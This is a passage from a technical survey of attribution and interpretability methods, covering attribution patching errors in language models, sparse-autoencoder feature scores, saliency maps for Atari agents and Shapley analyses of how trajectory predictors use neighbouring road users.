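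Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both remedies AtP\*. To bound what it still misses, they patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and compare the results with and without each component. They evaluate how well AtP\* ranks components, but present no evidence on how close its estimated effect sizes are to the actual ones.

### How large the errors are

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared the sizes of the estimated and exact effects for connections between components. They found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were about twice as large on average. For one badly overestimated connection, they moved the activation gradually towards its replacement and found that the effect rose steeply at first and then levelled off. The policy f = p² behaves in the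 same way. When p goes from 1 to 0, the output falls by 1, but the slope at the start is 2, so the gradient predicts a fall of 2.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on 14 combinations of model and task, six of which are in the table. Each figure is the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model predicts who receives an object, and the other prompt swaps the names. In the fact task, the model completes a factual statement, and the other prompt has a random token in one position.

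| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature, 1 step | With curvature, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
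| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

The curvature columns add the term with H from the Taylor expansion, either once or in five smaller steps toward the replacement. Adding this term removes most of the error for three of the models on the name task. In Pythia-410M, the change in activation is so large that a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error.

Every method leaves most of the error in place on the fact task. This is surprising, because the average gradient between a and a′, multiplied by the change, equals the exact effect if the average uses enough points. The response may change too abruptly for ten points to capture, or the error may have another source, such as limited numerical precision.

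Zhang and Wang also show that the relevant curvature comes from the whole network downstream of the patched component. This curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Whether a single neuron is in a flat part of its activation function is therefore a poor predictor of the error.

However, the curvature correction takes one forward and two backward passes for each component, while patching the component takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. For a single component, the correction therefore seems more useful for understanding the error than for avoiding it.

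### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found a cheaper way to use several gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the linear estimate to connections, and their version, EAP-IG, borrows the path from integrated gradients. It moves the whole input from one prompt's embeddings (the numbers that represent its tokens) to the other's in m steps. For a connection from component u to component v, the score is:

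score = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v) at step k

L is the output measure. Each step yields gradients for every connection at once, so their usual five steps take five backward passes. Averaging helps when the gradient is zero at the original prompt but not further along the path. The scores are still approximate because all the activations change together along the path, whereas a patch changes only one.

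Researchers developed EAP-IG to find better circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's connections that performs a task, and it is faithful if the model still performs the task when they patch every connection outside it. EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than EAP.

A method can find better circuits without estimating individual effects more accurately. In the crate policy where either reading is enough, changing one reading has no effect, so each reading's exact score is zero. But a circuit that omits both readings fails completely. A good circuit must keep at least one of them, and exact individual scores provide no basis for keeping either.

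Many comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, whose circuit track builds circuits of different sizes from each method's scores and measures how well they reproduce the full model's behaviour. In the benchmark's original comparison, attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduced GIM, a method designed for such circuits that changes how gradients pass back through softmax and normalisation. Zhang and Wang found that GIM's estimates for single components were significantly worse than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They reasonably treat this as a difference in purpose, but it means that a leaderboard of circuits cannot show which method best estimates the effect of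 one change.

Where a method takes its gradient can also complicate a comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that, in the benchmark's versions, EAP uses the gradient at the original input, while EAP-IG with one step uses the one at the replacement input. For a change in f = p² between p = 0 and p = 1, the gradient at p = 0 predicts no change, while the gradient at p = 1 predicts twice the true change.

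### Replacing the gradient

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. During that pass, it treats the attention weights and the scale factor in each normalisation layer as constants.

Relevance patching does something similar for GELU, a common activation function that multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs and is flat at the bottom of the dip, near x = −0.75. Replacing that input with 0 raises the output by 0.17, but the gradient predicts no change. Relevance patching holds Φ at its current value of 0.23 and correctly predicts a rise of 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17. The match is exact only because the replacement is 0. If the replacement were 1, the output would rise by 1.01, but relevance patching would predict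 0.40.

On 100 pairs of prompts for the name task, relevance patching estimates for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. A few extreme errors can sharply lower such a correlation, so 0.006 doesn't mean that every estimate was useless. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its scores by training, also found that its rankings differed from those of other methods mainly in where they placed the MLPs.

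### Correcting many estimates with a few measurements

Another approach keeps the gradient estimates and corrects them using a sample of measured errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors for different neurons on the same prompt tend to have the same sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of neurons spread across high and low estimates, takes the median error and adds it to every unmeasured estimate. It uses the remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

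This lowered the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, with 256 exact measurements in a layer of 14,336 neurons, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead used the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, the result got worse in eight of nine settings.

Corrections learned on some prompts can also help on others, though less reliably. They reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task in two models but raised it by 52% on the name task in one of those models. Such a correction therefore needs testing on new inputs before anyone relies on it.

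### Scores for sparse-autoencoder features

The methods so far estimate the effect of a specific replacement. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, asked whether general attribution scores also predict the results of interventions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs rewrites the output of layer 7 in GPT-2 Small as 32,768 features.

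They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. One probe was linear and the other had a hidden layer. They computed each feature's attribution for each probe's output and averaged it over 2,000 sentences. Then they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much the gap between the logits for "wonderful" and "awful" changed.

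The table gives rank correlations between the scores and these changes for 116 features. "Size" ignores the sign of the change, and "direction" keeps it.

| Score | Linear probe, size | Linear probe, direction | Nonlinear probe, size | Nonlinear probe, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient times change from baseline | 0.256 | −0.054 | 0.197 | −0.031 |
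| Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 | −0.011 | none |

Six results remained significant after correction for the number of tests: the three correlations of 0.256, the two of about 0.28 and the 0.410 for the linear probe's weights. None of the three attribution methods predicted direction. With 116 features, a correlation of 0.27 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.43, so even the link with size may be quite weak. In a separate check with ten random draws of 20 features, no result was significant after correction across the draws.

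The attribution scores could be correct despite the weak correlations, because they explain the probe, while the interventions change GPT-2. For the linear probe, all three methods give exact Shapley values. But if GPT-2 uses a feature differently from the probe, even a perfect explanation of the probe will fail to predict what GPT-2 does.

Averaging also helps explain the near-zero result for direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 sentences and its mean in 100 baseline sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference is mostly due to chance. If a feature has a weight of 2 and means of 0.50 and 0.48, its score is 0.04. Another baseline sample with a mean of 0.53 would make the score −0.06. The weight doesn't depend on this difference, which probably explains why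 it predicted direction much better.

Scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging. In a test that removed features from 100 sentences, these scores had correlations with direction between 0.09 and 0.14, which are weak but better than the negative correlations for the averaged scores.

SHAP, integrated gradients and the gradient method agreed much more with each other than with the interventions. On the nonlinear probe, the rank correlations between these methods were 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

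Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they deleted the only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly. All these results come from one layer of one small model on one task, so they don't establish how well attribution works for other features.

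### Replacing another agent's action

For a policy, the other agent's action is already an input, so the same expansion applies to it directly. If the action block changes from p to p′ and everything else stays the same, the estimate is:

estimated change in output = (p′ − p) · ∂f/∂p

With a one-hot encoding, switching from "up" to "down" changes one input from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The estimate is then the gradient for "down" minus the gradient for "up".

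A single backward pass estimates the effect of every alternative action of every other agent at one step. With 20 other cars and five possible actions each, every car has four actions it didn't take, which gives 80 alternatives per step and 80,000 over 1,000 steps. The gradient method needs 1,000 backward passes for the episode, while exact replacement needs 80,000 extra runs of the policy.

Discrete actions are a hard case for this estimate because there is no small step from "up" to "down". Policy C, which switches at p = 0.5, shows how the errors depend on the size of the change and on where it starts:

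| Change in p | Gradient estimate | With curvature | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.5 | −0.21 | −0.37 | −0.38 |
| 1 to 0 | −0.0009 | −0.010 | −0.9999 |

Adding the curvature term nearly corrects the estimate for the small change but barely improves the one for the large change, though it can still help flag unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the gradient estimate and recommend treating the estimate as suspect if the ratio is above 0.3. For the change from 1 to 0, the ratio is 10. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. A ReLU network can be exactly flat, with no gradient and no curvature, and then the only warning is the estimate of zero.

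The choice of output can also make the gradient useless. Suppose the output is a smooth measure of how far the policy's action probabilities move from their values at the actual input, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its gradient at that input is zero for every agent, because the divergence is zero there and can't be negative. The log-probability of an action or the gap between two logits doesn't have this problem.

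Two teammates' messages can be redundant, so that either is enough on its own, as with the two readings in policy A. In that case, only replacing both together shows that the policy depends on them.

Robot policies provide some direct evidence, although the changed input was a written instruction, not another agent's action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. In GR00T N1.7, the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect for the changes the paper calls directional, but the measured effect was negative. For other changes, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones.

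Gradient estimates that are accurate for one policy may therefore be inaccurate for another, so a developer should check a sample of them by exact replacement. The sample should include actions with low estimates, because checking only the highest would never reveal a dependence that the gradient missed. If one in ten actions with low estimates has a large effect, checking 22 of these actions at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that does.

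## Atari agents: saliency maps against changed games

Agents that play Atari games usually see only the screen. The policy receives an enemy's position through the pixels that show the enemy, so the action block moves around the image. Most enemies in these games follow fixed programs, but the agent still has to respond to them. Researchers often draw a saliency map over the screen and infer from the highlighted characters what the agent is responding to. Experimenters can check such inferences directly by moving a character, letting the game draw the new screen and rerunning the agent.

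### Blurring the screen

Until 2018, the main tool for this purpose was the vanilla gradient, called Jacobian saliency in this literature. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) found the gradient maps hard to interpret. They argued that a gradient can point towards changes without physical meaning, because following it tends to produce an image that would never appear in the game. Blurring one small region of the image is easier to understand. If the region contains the ball in Pong, the agent becomes less certain where the ball is.

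Their method mixes each frame with a blurred copy of itself, so that the blur is strongest at a chosen location and fades out over a few pixels. It then compares the logits z before the change with the logits z′ after it, summing over all actions a:

blur score at a location = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

A second map applies the same formula to the value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues tested every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80-by-80 frame, which takes 256 extra runs of the network.

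They interpret the change in logits as an approximate slope in the direction of the blur. The score is therefore related to the gradient, but it measures the effect of one recognisable change at each location. They used logits because these gave sharper maps, but this means the score can be positive even when the policy doesn't change. For example, a blur that raised all six of an agent's logits by 1 would leave the policy unchanged but score 3.

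The researchers tested the method by giving agents a known cue to rely on and checking whether the saliency maps revealed that reliance. They encoded an expert agent's preferred action in a few pixels at the top of each frame and trained new agents to predict the expert's policy. Control agents received random values in the same pixels. Both kinds of agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The blur maps showed a clear difference between them in all three games tested. In a survey of 31 students, the share who judged the control agent more robust rose from 36% to 58% after they saw the maps.

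This is good evidence that the method can find a strong dependence on an isolated patch of the screen. Most of the paper's other interpretations had no comparable check. In Pong, for example, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that exploited a predictable opponent. But their agents had memory, and the method blurs only the current frame, so an agent that remembered where the ball and the opponent had just been could depend heavily on both and still produce this map.

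### Separating the chosen action from the rest

The blur score combines changes in the policy's outputs for all actions, so it can highlight things that have little to do with the action the agent took. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which White traps the black rook and queen with a bishop. Removing White's own queen makes the position worse whatever White plays, so earlier methods highlight that queen even though it has no part in the trap.

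Their method, SARFA, uses two quantities. Both come from a softmax over the agent's action values, which are its estimates of the future reward from each action:

- **Specificity** is Δp, the fall in the chosen action's probability when a feature is removed.
- **Relevance** is K = 1/(1 + D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of the remaining actions before and after the removal, rescaled to add up to 1.

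The score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, 2KΔp/(K + Δp). Suppose an agent chooses up, stay and down with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and hiding the rival changes these to 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15. The probability of up falls by 0.2, so Δp is 0.2. Stay is still three times as likely as down, so K is 1 and the score is 0.33. If hiding a wall instead changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.15 and 0.45, Δp is still 0.2, but down is now three times as likely as stay. K falls to 0.65 and the score to 0.31.

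By design, SARFA thus gives a lower score to a rival that also affects the agent's second choice. This makes it useful for finding what supported one particular action, but less suitable for measuring the rival's total effect on the policy.

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA mainly on chess. Forty players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map and 41% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method. SARFA's maps also best matched the pieces that three experts had marked as important in 100 puzzles. Both results show that the maps agree with good human reasoning about chess, which may differ from the engine's calculations. For Atari, they give only example images.

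In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), Huber, Limmer and André ran the missing tests on four games. When they randomised the output layer of the agents' networks, the blur maps changed surprisingly little. Scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on that layer, which supports the criticism by Puri and colleagues.

They also covered the whole screen, uncovered the highest-ranked pixels first, and recorded how quickly the agent's preference for its original action returned. SARFA did best in Ms. Pac-Man when black pixels covered the screen, scoring 1.70 against 0.15 for blur maps and 0.06 for random maps. When randomly coloured pixels covered the screen, SARFA scored −0.74, worse than random maps at −0.22. A version of SARFA that removed features with noise instead of black patches did well with the random cover and poorly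 with the black one. SARFA's success therefore depended on whether the map and the test removed information in a similar way. No method did well on every version of the test.

### Turning a map into a testable claim

All of these tests alter pixels. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, asked whether researchers' interpretations of saliency maps hold when the game itself changes. In 11 of the 90 papers they searched, they found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three of those came with a further experiment, and none of the 21 claims based on gradient maps did.

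Some claims were too vague to test, such as one that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend that each claim state which objects are salient, what learned representation this implies, and what behaviour results from that representation. An experimenter can then change the objects while preserving whatever the representation is supposed to capture, and check whether the saliency matches what the claim predicts.

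They made the changes with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which the experimenter can set the position of every object. The game then draws the screen in the usual way, so the image contains no blurred or grey patches, though the objects may be arranged in a way that never arises in play. They trained one agent for each of two games and compared gradient maps, blur maps and object maps, which are made by hiding a whole object behind the background colour. They measured an object's saliency as the average over a small box around it.

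### Enemy distance in Amidar

In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues tracked five enemies, which seemed more salient when they were close to the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and therefore avoided collisions. If so, an enemy's saliency should be negatively correlated with its distance from the player.

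They first recorded each enemy's saliency and its distance from the player (horizontal plus vertical) over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. Then they moved enemies that were salient at a given moment closer to the player or farther away, and measured their saliency again. The table gives the correlations between distance and saliency.

| Enemy | Object map, observed | Object map, moved | Blur map, observed | Blur map, moved | Gradient map, observed | Gradient map, moved |
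|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 | −0.055 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 | −0.145 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 | −0.113 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 | −0.087 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 | −0.076 | 0 |

Atrey and colleagues conclude that distance has at most a very weak causal effect on saliency. For object maps, the observed correlations differ in sign. The value of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, because a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would have a p-value far below the reported 0.35.

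The paper describes the blur and gradient results as "no correlation", which is too strong. All ten observed correlations are negative, as the original claim predicts, and nine have p-values below 0.05. These p-values exaggerate the evidence, since consecutive frames are nearly alike and all the frames come from one episode. The relationship is also weak. Distance accounts for 4% to 10% of the variation in blur saliency and at most 2% in gradient saliency, so it would be wrong to conclude from the maps that proximity largely determines an enemy's saliency.

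The intervention is less informative than it looks because its estimates are imprecise. For enemy 3, blur saliency changed by −0.065 per unit of distance in ordinary play and by −0.039 when the experimenters moved the enemy. The second figure has a p-value of 0.92, which implies a standard error of about 0.4, several times the effect in ordinary play. The estimates for enemies 2, 4 and 5 are also too imprecise. Enemy 1, which had more measurements, did become more salient when it was closer, with a p-value of 0.01. This is also weak evidence, because ten tests would produce at least one p-value this low about 10% of the time even if none of the effects existed.

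The zeros reported for the gradient are not usable as evidence. The paper lists a slope of 0, a correlation of 0 and a p-value of 0 for every enemy, and no valid regression gives that combination. The measured saliency may never have varied, which would make the correlation undefined. Saturation or a measurement fault could have kept it constant.

More importantly, the experiment measured how the maps changed with the enemies, not how the agent's behavior did. Even a perfectly accurate map would show no correlation if the agent ignored distance, or if it responded to the route an enemy would have to take, since two characters can be close together on the screen but far apart along the passages. To find out how much the agent weighted an enemy, the experimenters could have recorded its action probabilities before and after moving that enemy. Comparing those changes with the saliency scores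 would also have tested the maps' accuracy.

### Bricks, scores and what defenders can answer

The other two cases raise the same issue. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and agents often seem to dig a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel is highly salient, which is popularly explained as the agent having learned to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways or reflected the scene. The saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, so it didn't simply follow the tunnel.

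The experiment rested on the assumption that an agent with a concept of tunnels would treat all tunnels alike. But the agent may have learned to use tunnels in only some positions, in which case the maps should have changed. The experiment is evidence against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but it doesn't show that the maps misrepresent the network.

In the third case, the score displayed on the Amidar screen was often as salient as the player. The experimenters froze the displayed number, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random values. The agent collected less reward, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same pattern as before. The maps therefore couldn't be used to predict how much each change would harm the agent's performance. They did correctly show that the agent's play depended on the displayed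 score, which was surprising because the display should have been irrelevant.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool that can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them. This seems right even though the Amidar measurements are weak. An explanation based on a map can be false even when the map is accurate about the pixels, and only a further experiment can show whether the explanation is true.

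Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, give an example of using saliency maps for exploratory debugging. In Breakout and Seaquest, they judged the vanilla gradient too noisy for debugging and Guided Backprop the best method. One of their networks scored more than 3,000 points in Seaquest despite programming errors. The maps for the part of the network that estimates value looked chaotic, which led the researchers to two mistakes there. They could confirm the errors in the code, so the maps were useful whether or not they explain individual actions.

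They were less successful at finding what drove a particular action. They expected Grad-CAM to highlight the fish the Seaquest agent was chasing or avoiding, but found no sign of this. They also dispute the view that Guided Backprop acts like an edge detector, but they judged the maps by eye and didn't randomise the networks' weights. Another of their Seaquest agents stayed at one depth, and its maps showed little weight on fish elsewhere. They predicted it would cope badly if the fish began to move differently, but didn't change the game to test this.

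### Following attention through training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond to Atrey and colleagues by combining saliency maps with tests of behaviour. They score the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation, then add up the scores for each object, such as the ball or a paddle, to get its share of relevance, which they call attention. They repeat the measurement throughout training on the same 50 screens, so any change in the shares must come from the network.

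In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn from a store of past experience, ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO, which learn from recent play. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display or the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

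This is stronger evidence than a map alone, because the shares matched which agents failed. The pattern also held within one algorithm, since DQN agents with a smaller replay buffer had lower shares on the bricks and were harmed less by the new colour. Gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps all reproduced the high shares for DQN and QR-DQN. However, SmoothGrad also assigned the bricks a larger share than the other methods did for the PPO and A2C agents, which the new colour did not harm.

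The shares are harder to interpret as absolute amounts. Summing relevance over pixels can favour large objects, and doubling the size of the ball raised its share even in an untrained agent. The researchers also compute relevance for a layer that, in A2C and PPO, feeds both the policy and the value estimate, so the result does not isolate the choice of action.

Beylier and colleagues applied the method to a simplified version of Pong, which comes closer to measuring how much weight a policy gives a rival. Attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the ball, the opponent's paddle and the agent's own paddle. In versions with a second ball, the agents mostly went for whichever ball had the larger share of attention, even after the two balls swapped colours. The researchers ran no similar test for the opponent's paddle, so its share remains unconfirmed.

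In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) used the original Atari Pong to test the rival's role. Their agents scored well, and the saliency maps seemed to show sensible reasons for their actions. But when the researchers made the rival paddle invisible while leaving it in play, the agents could no longer catch the ball. The game's program makes the rival follow the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching the rival.

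The missing paddle also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which might explain part of the failure, as in the experiments that hid a rival's position from simulated robots. But Delfosse and colleagues also built agents that choose actions based on a list of readable quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and could correct the problem in these agents by removing quantities based on the rival's position. This supports their explanation, though in a different kind of agent. A map that highlights the ball and both paddles would look reasonable whether the agent was tracking the ball or copying its rival, and hiding the rival shows which it was doing.

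### A differentiable game machine

Changing the game reveals an agent's dependence on a character, but a gradient map only scores individual pixels. A differentiable version of the game could connect the two methods. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes two software versions of the Atari 2600 console that can compute gradients. On all 64 games tested, both versions exactly matched the reference emulator's memory contents and every pixel on its screen.

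The console works in whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions, which have no useful derivatives. The new emulators therefore run the exact program in the forward pass and use smooth substitutes in the backward pass, which produces surrogate gradients rather than true derivatives of the console.

The researchers know how the console works, so they can check whether an attribution identifies the right part of it. Knowing this does not explain how an agent that plays on the console works, and the paper neither studies a trained agent nor ranks attribution methods. Its gradient study is a qualitative demonstration on one scene from Space Invaders, in which the joystick moves a cannon left and right.

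The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero because the cannon's horizontal position is a whole number, which would wrongly suggest that the joystick has no effect. Maier and colleagues replaced the whole-number position with one that can vary smoothly between pixels. The gradient for "right" was then nonzero only on the cannon. They also calculated the gradient in reverse, from a rightward movement of the cannon to the joystick inputs, and got +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down, which matches the controls.

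For a trained agent, the chain rule could join the two systems. With y as the log-probability of an action and q as an enemy's position:

∂y/∂q = Σ over pixels of (∂y/∂pixel) × (∂pixel/∂q)

The agent's network supplies the first factor and the emulator supplies the second. This would replace thousands of pixel scores with a single sensitivity to the enemy's position, which is closer to what the Amidar study set out to examine. This sensitivity would still be a slope at one point, and the surrogate could add errors. The emulator also makes the exact test easier. An experimenter could overwrite an enemy's position in the console's memory, redraw the screen and compare the agent's action probabilities. One of the two versions runs about 3 million steps per second on a single graphics card, so the experimenter could repeat this in a very large number of situations.

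## Road traffic: how much predictors use other road users

Many self-driving cars use a trajectory predictor, a network that receives the recent positions of everyone nearby and forecasts where one of them, the target, will go next. A predictor forecasts motion and doesn't choose actions, so it isn't a policy, but the measurement problem is the same. The target takes the place of the observing agent, its neighbours are the other agents, and their recent movements form the action blocks. Attribution is then used to measure how much the forecast depends on each block.

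Unlike most policies, a predictor has a correct answer to compare with, because the recording shows where the target went. Researchers can therefore measure whether including a neighbour in the input makes the forecast better or worse. The two most detailed studies both did this with Shapley values, an alternative to gradients that takes more computation.

### Scoring neighbours by forecast error

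Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, designed their method for predictors with three parts. The first encodes the target's own past. The second computes a vector Eⱼ that describes the interaction between the target and each neighbour j, and combines these vectors, for example by averaging them:

Ē = Σⱼ AⱼEⱼ / Σⱼ Aⱼ

Here Aⱼ is 1 if the model treats j as a neighbour and 0 otherwise. The third part turns the encoded past and Ē into a forecast. The researchers remove a neighbour by setting its Aⱼ to 0, which cuts its link to the target. The target's own past has no such link, so they replace it with the past of someone standing still.

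The output they score is the forecast's error. For models that produce a probability distribution, this is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low if the model gave the true path a high probability. One model, PECNet, produces only a set of possible paths, so they use min-ADE, the average distance between the true path and the closest path in the set. They then compute each neighbour's Shapley value for this error. A positive contribution means the neighbour made the forecast more accurate.

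Neighbours differ from scene to scene, so there is no fixed list of features to average over a dataset. Makansi and colleagues instead take the largest contribution in each scene and average these maxima:

social interaction score = mean over scenes of maxⱼ φⱼ

where φⱼ is the contribution of neighbour j. They chose the maximum because usually only a few neighbours affect the target. For example, if the contributions are 0.6, 0 and −0.4 in one scene and 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in another, the score is 0.4. The neighbour that made the first forecast worse has no effect on the result, so the score can show that neighbours help but not that they harm.

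As a check, the researchers also added a random agent from another scene or time and computed its contribution. If a model distinguishes relevant neighbours from irrelevant ones, this agent's contribution should be near zero and those of real neighbours should be higher.

### Pedestrians, cars and basketball players

The study used three common benchmarks: ETH-UCY (pedestrians), the Stanford Drone Dataset, or SDD (pedestrians, cyclists and cars on a campus), and nuScenes (city driving). It also used SportVU, which records the movements of professional basketball players and the ball. The table gives each model's min-ADE with all neighbours present and with none.

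| Model | ETH-UCY | SDD | nuScenes | SportVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 0.45, 0.45 | not run | not run | not run |
| PECNet | not run | 9.29, 9.28 | not run | 7.95, 9.78 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.30, 0.31 | 1.35, 1.35 | 0.49, 0.49 | 4.86, 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | 0.30, 0.30 | 1.39, 1.39 | 0.26, 0.26 | 4.78, 7.49 |

On the first three datasets, removing every neighbour hardly changed the error. The social interaction scores were close to zero, and a random agent contributed almost as much as the most helpful real neighbour. Makansi and colleagues conclude that the models don't use interactions on these benchmarks, although the models' designers had credited interactions with part of the models' success. Social-STGCNN did get some benefit from neighbours on ETH-UCY, however, where removing them raised its NLL from −1.05 to −0.95.

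On SportVU, all three models tested did much worse without neighbours, and real neighbours contributed clearly more than a random agent. Part of that gap may come from comparing the best of ten neighbours with a single random agent, since the largest of ten noisy values tends to be positive even if none of the ten matters. The lack of a gap on the street datasets is more striking because the same bias would tend to produce one.

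Pedestrians may influence each other even when the score is near zero. Makansi and colleagues point out that the model may have failed to learn the influence. The target's own past path may also contain much of the same information, because it shows whether the target has already begun to step around another pedestrian.

Trajectron++Edge is the researchers' variant of Trajectron++, with a deeper encoder for the past and a separate link to each neighbour. It had the highest social interaction score on SportVU, which they attribute to its stronger encoders. But its error with neighbours was almost the same as that of Trajectron++, 4.78 against 4.86. The gap between its errors with and without neighbours is larger mostly because it does worse without them, 7.49 against 6.62. The variant therefore depends more on the other players without forecasting much better. Measuring how much accuracy the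 neighbours' movements add would require a model trained without neighbours from the start.

### Neighbours that make the forecast worse

In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) computed Shapley values for the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of newer predictors and kept the harmful neighbours in the analysis. They call neighbours that lower the error Super Agents and those that raise it Confounding Agents. Their insertion test starts with no neighbours and adds them one at a time, from the most helpful to the most harmful. The error falls as the helpful neighbours are added, then rises again.

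The table gives min-ADE at the start, the lowest point and the end of that process. QEANet and LAformer use nuScenes, and the other three use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, another large collection of recorded driving. The last column gives the share of the improvement that disappears when the harmful neighbours are added back.

| Model | No neighbours | Helpful only | All neighbours | Improvement lost |
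|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.116 | 0.961 | 1.053 | 59% |
| LAformer | 1.024 | 0.882 | 0.948 | 46% |
| MTR | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.700 | 3% |
| EDA | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.673 | 3% |
| BeTop | 1.221 | 0.912 | 0.988 | 25% |

Measured by NLL, QEANet loses 67% of the benefit and LAformer loses 75%. Jost and colleagues say the helpful and harmful contributions nearly cancel out. That is a fair description of these two models on NLL, but not of MTR and EDA, which keep almost all of the benefit.

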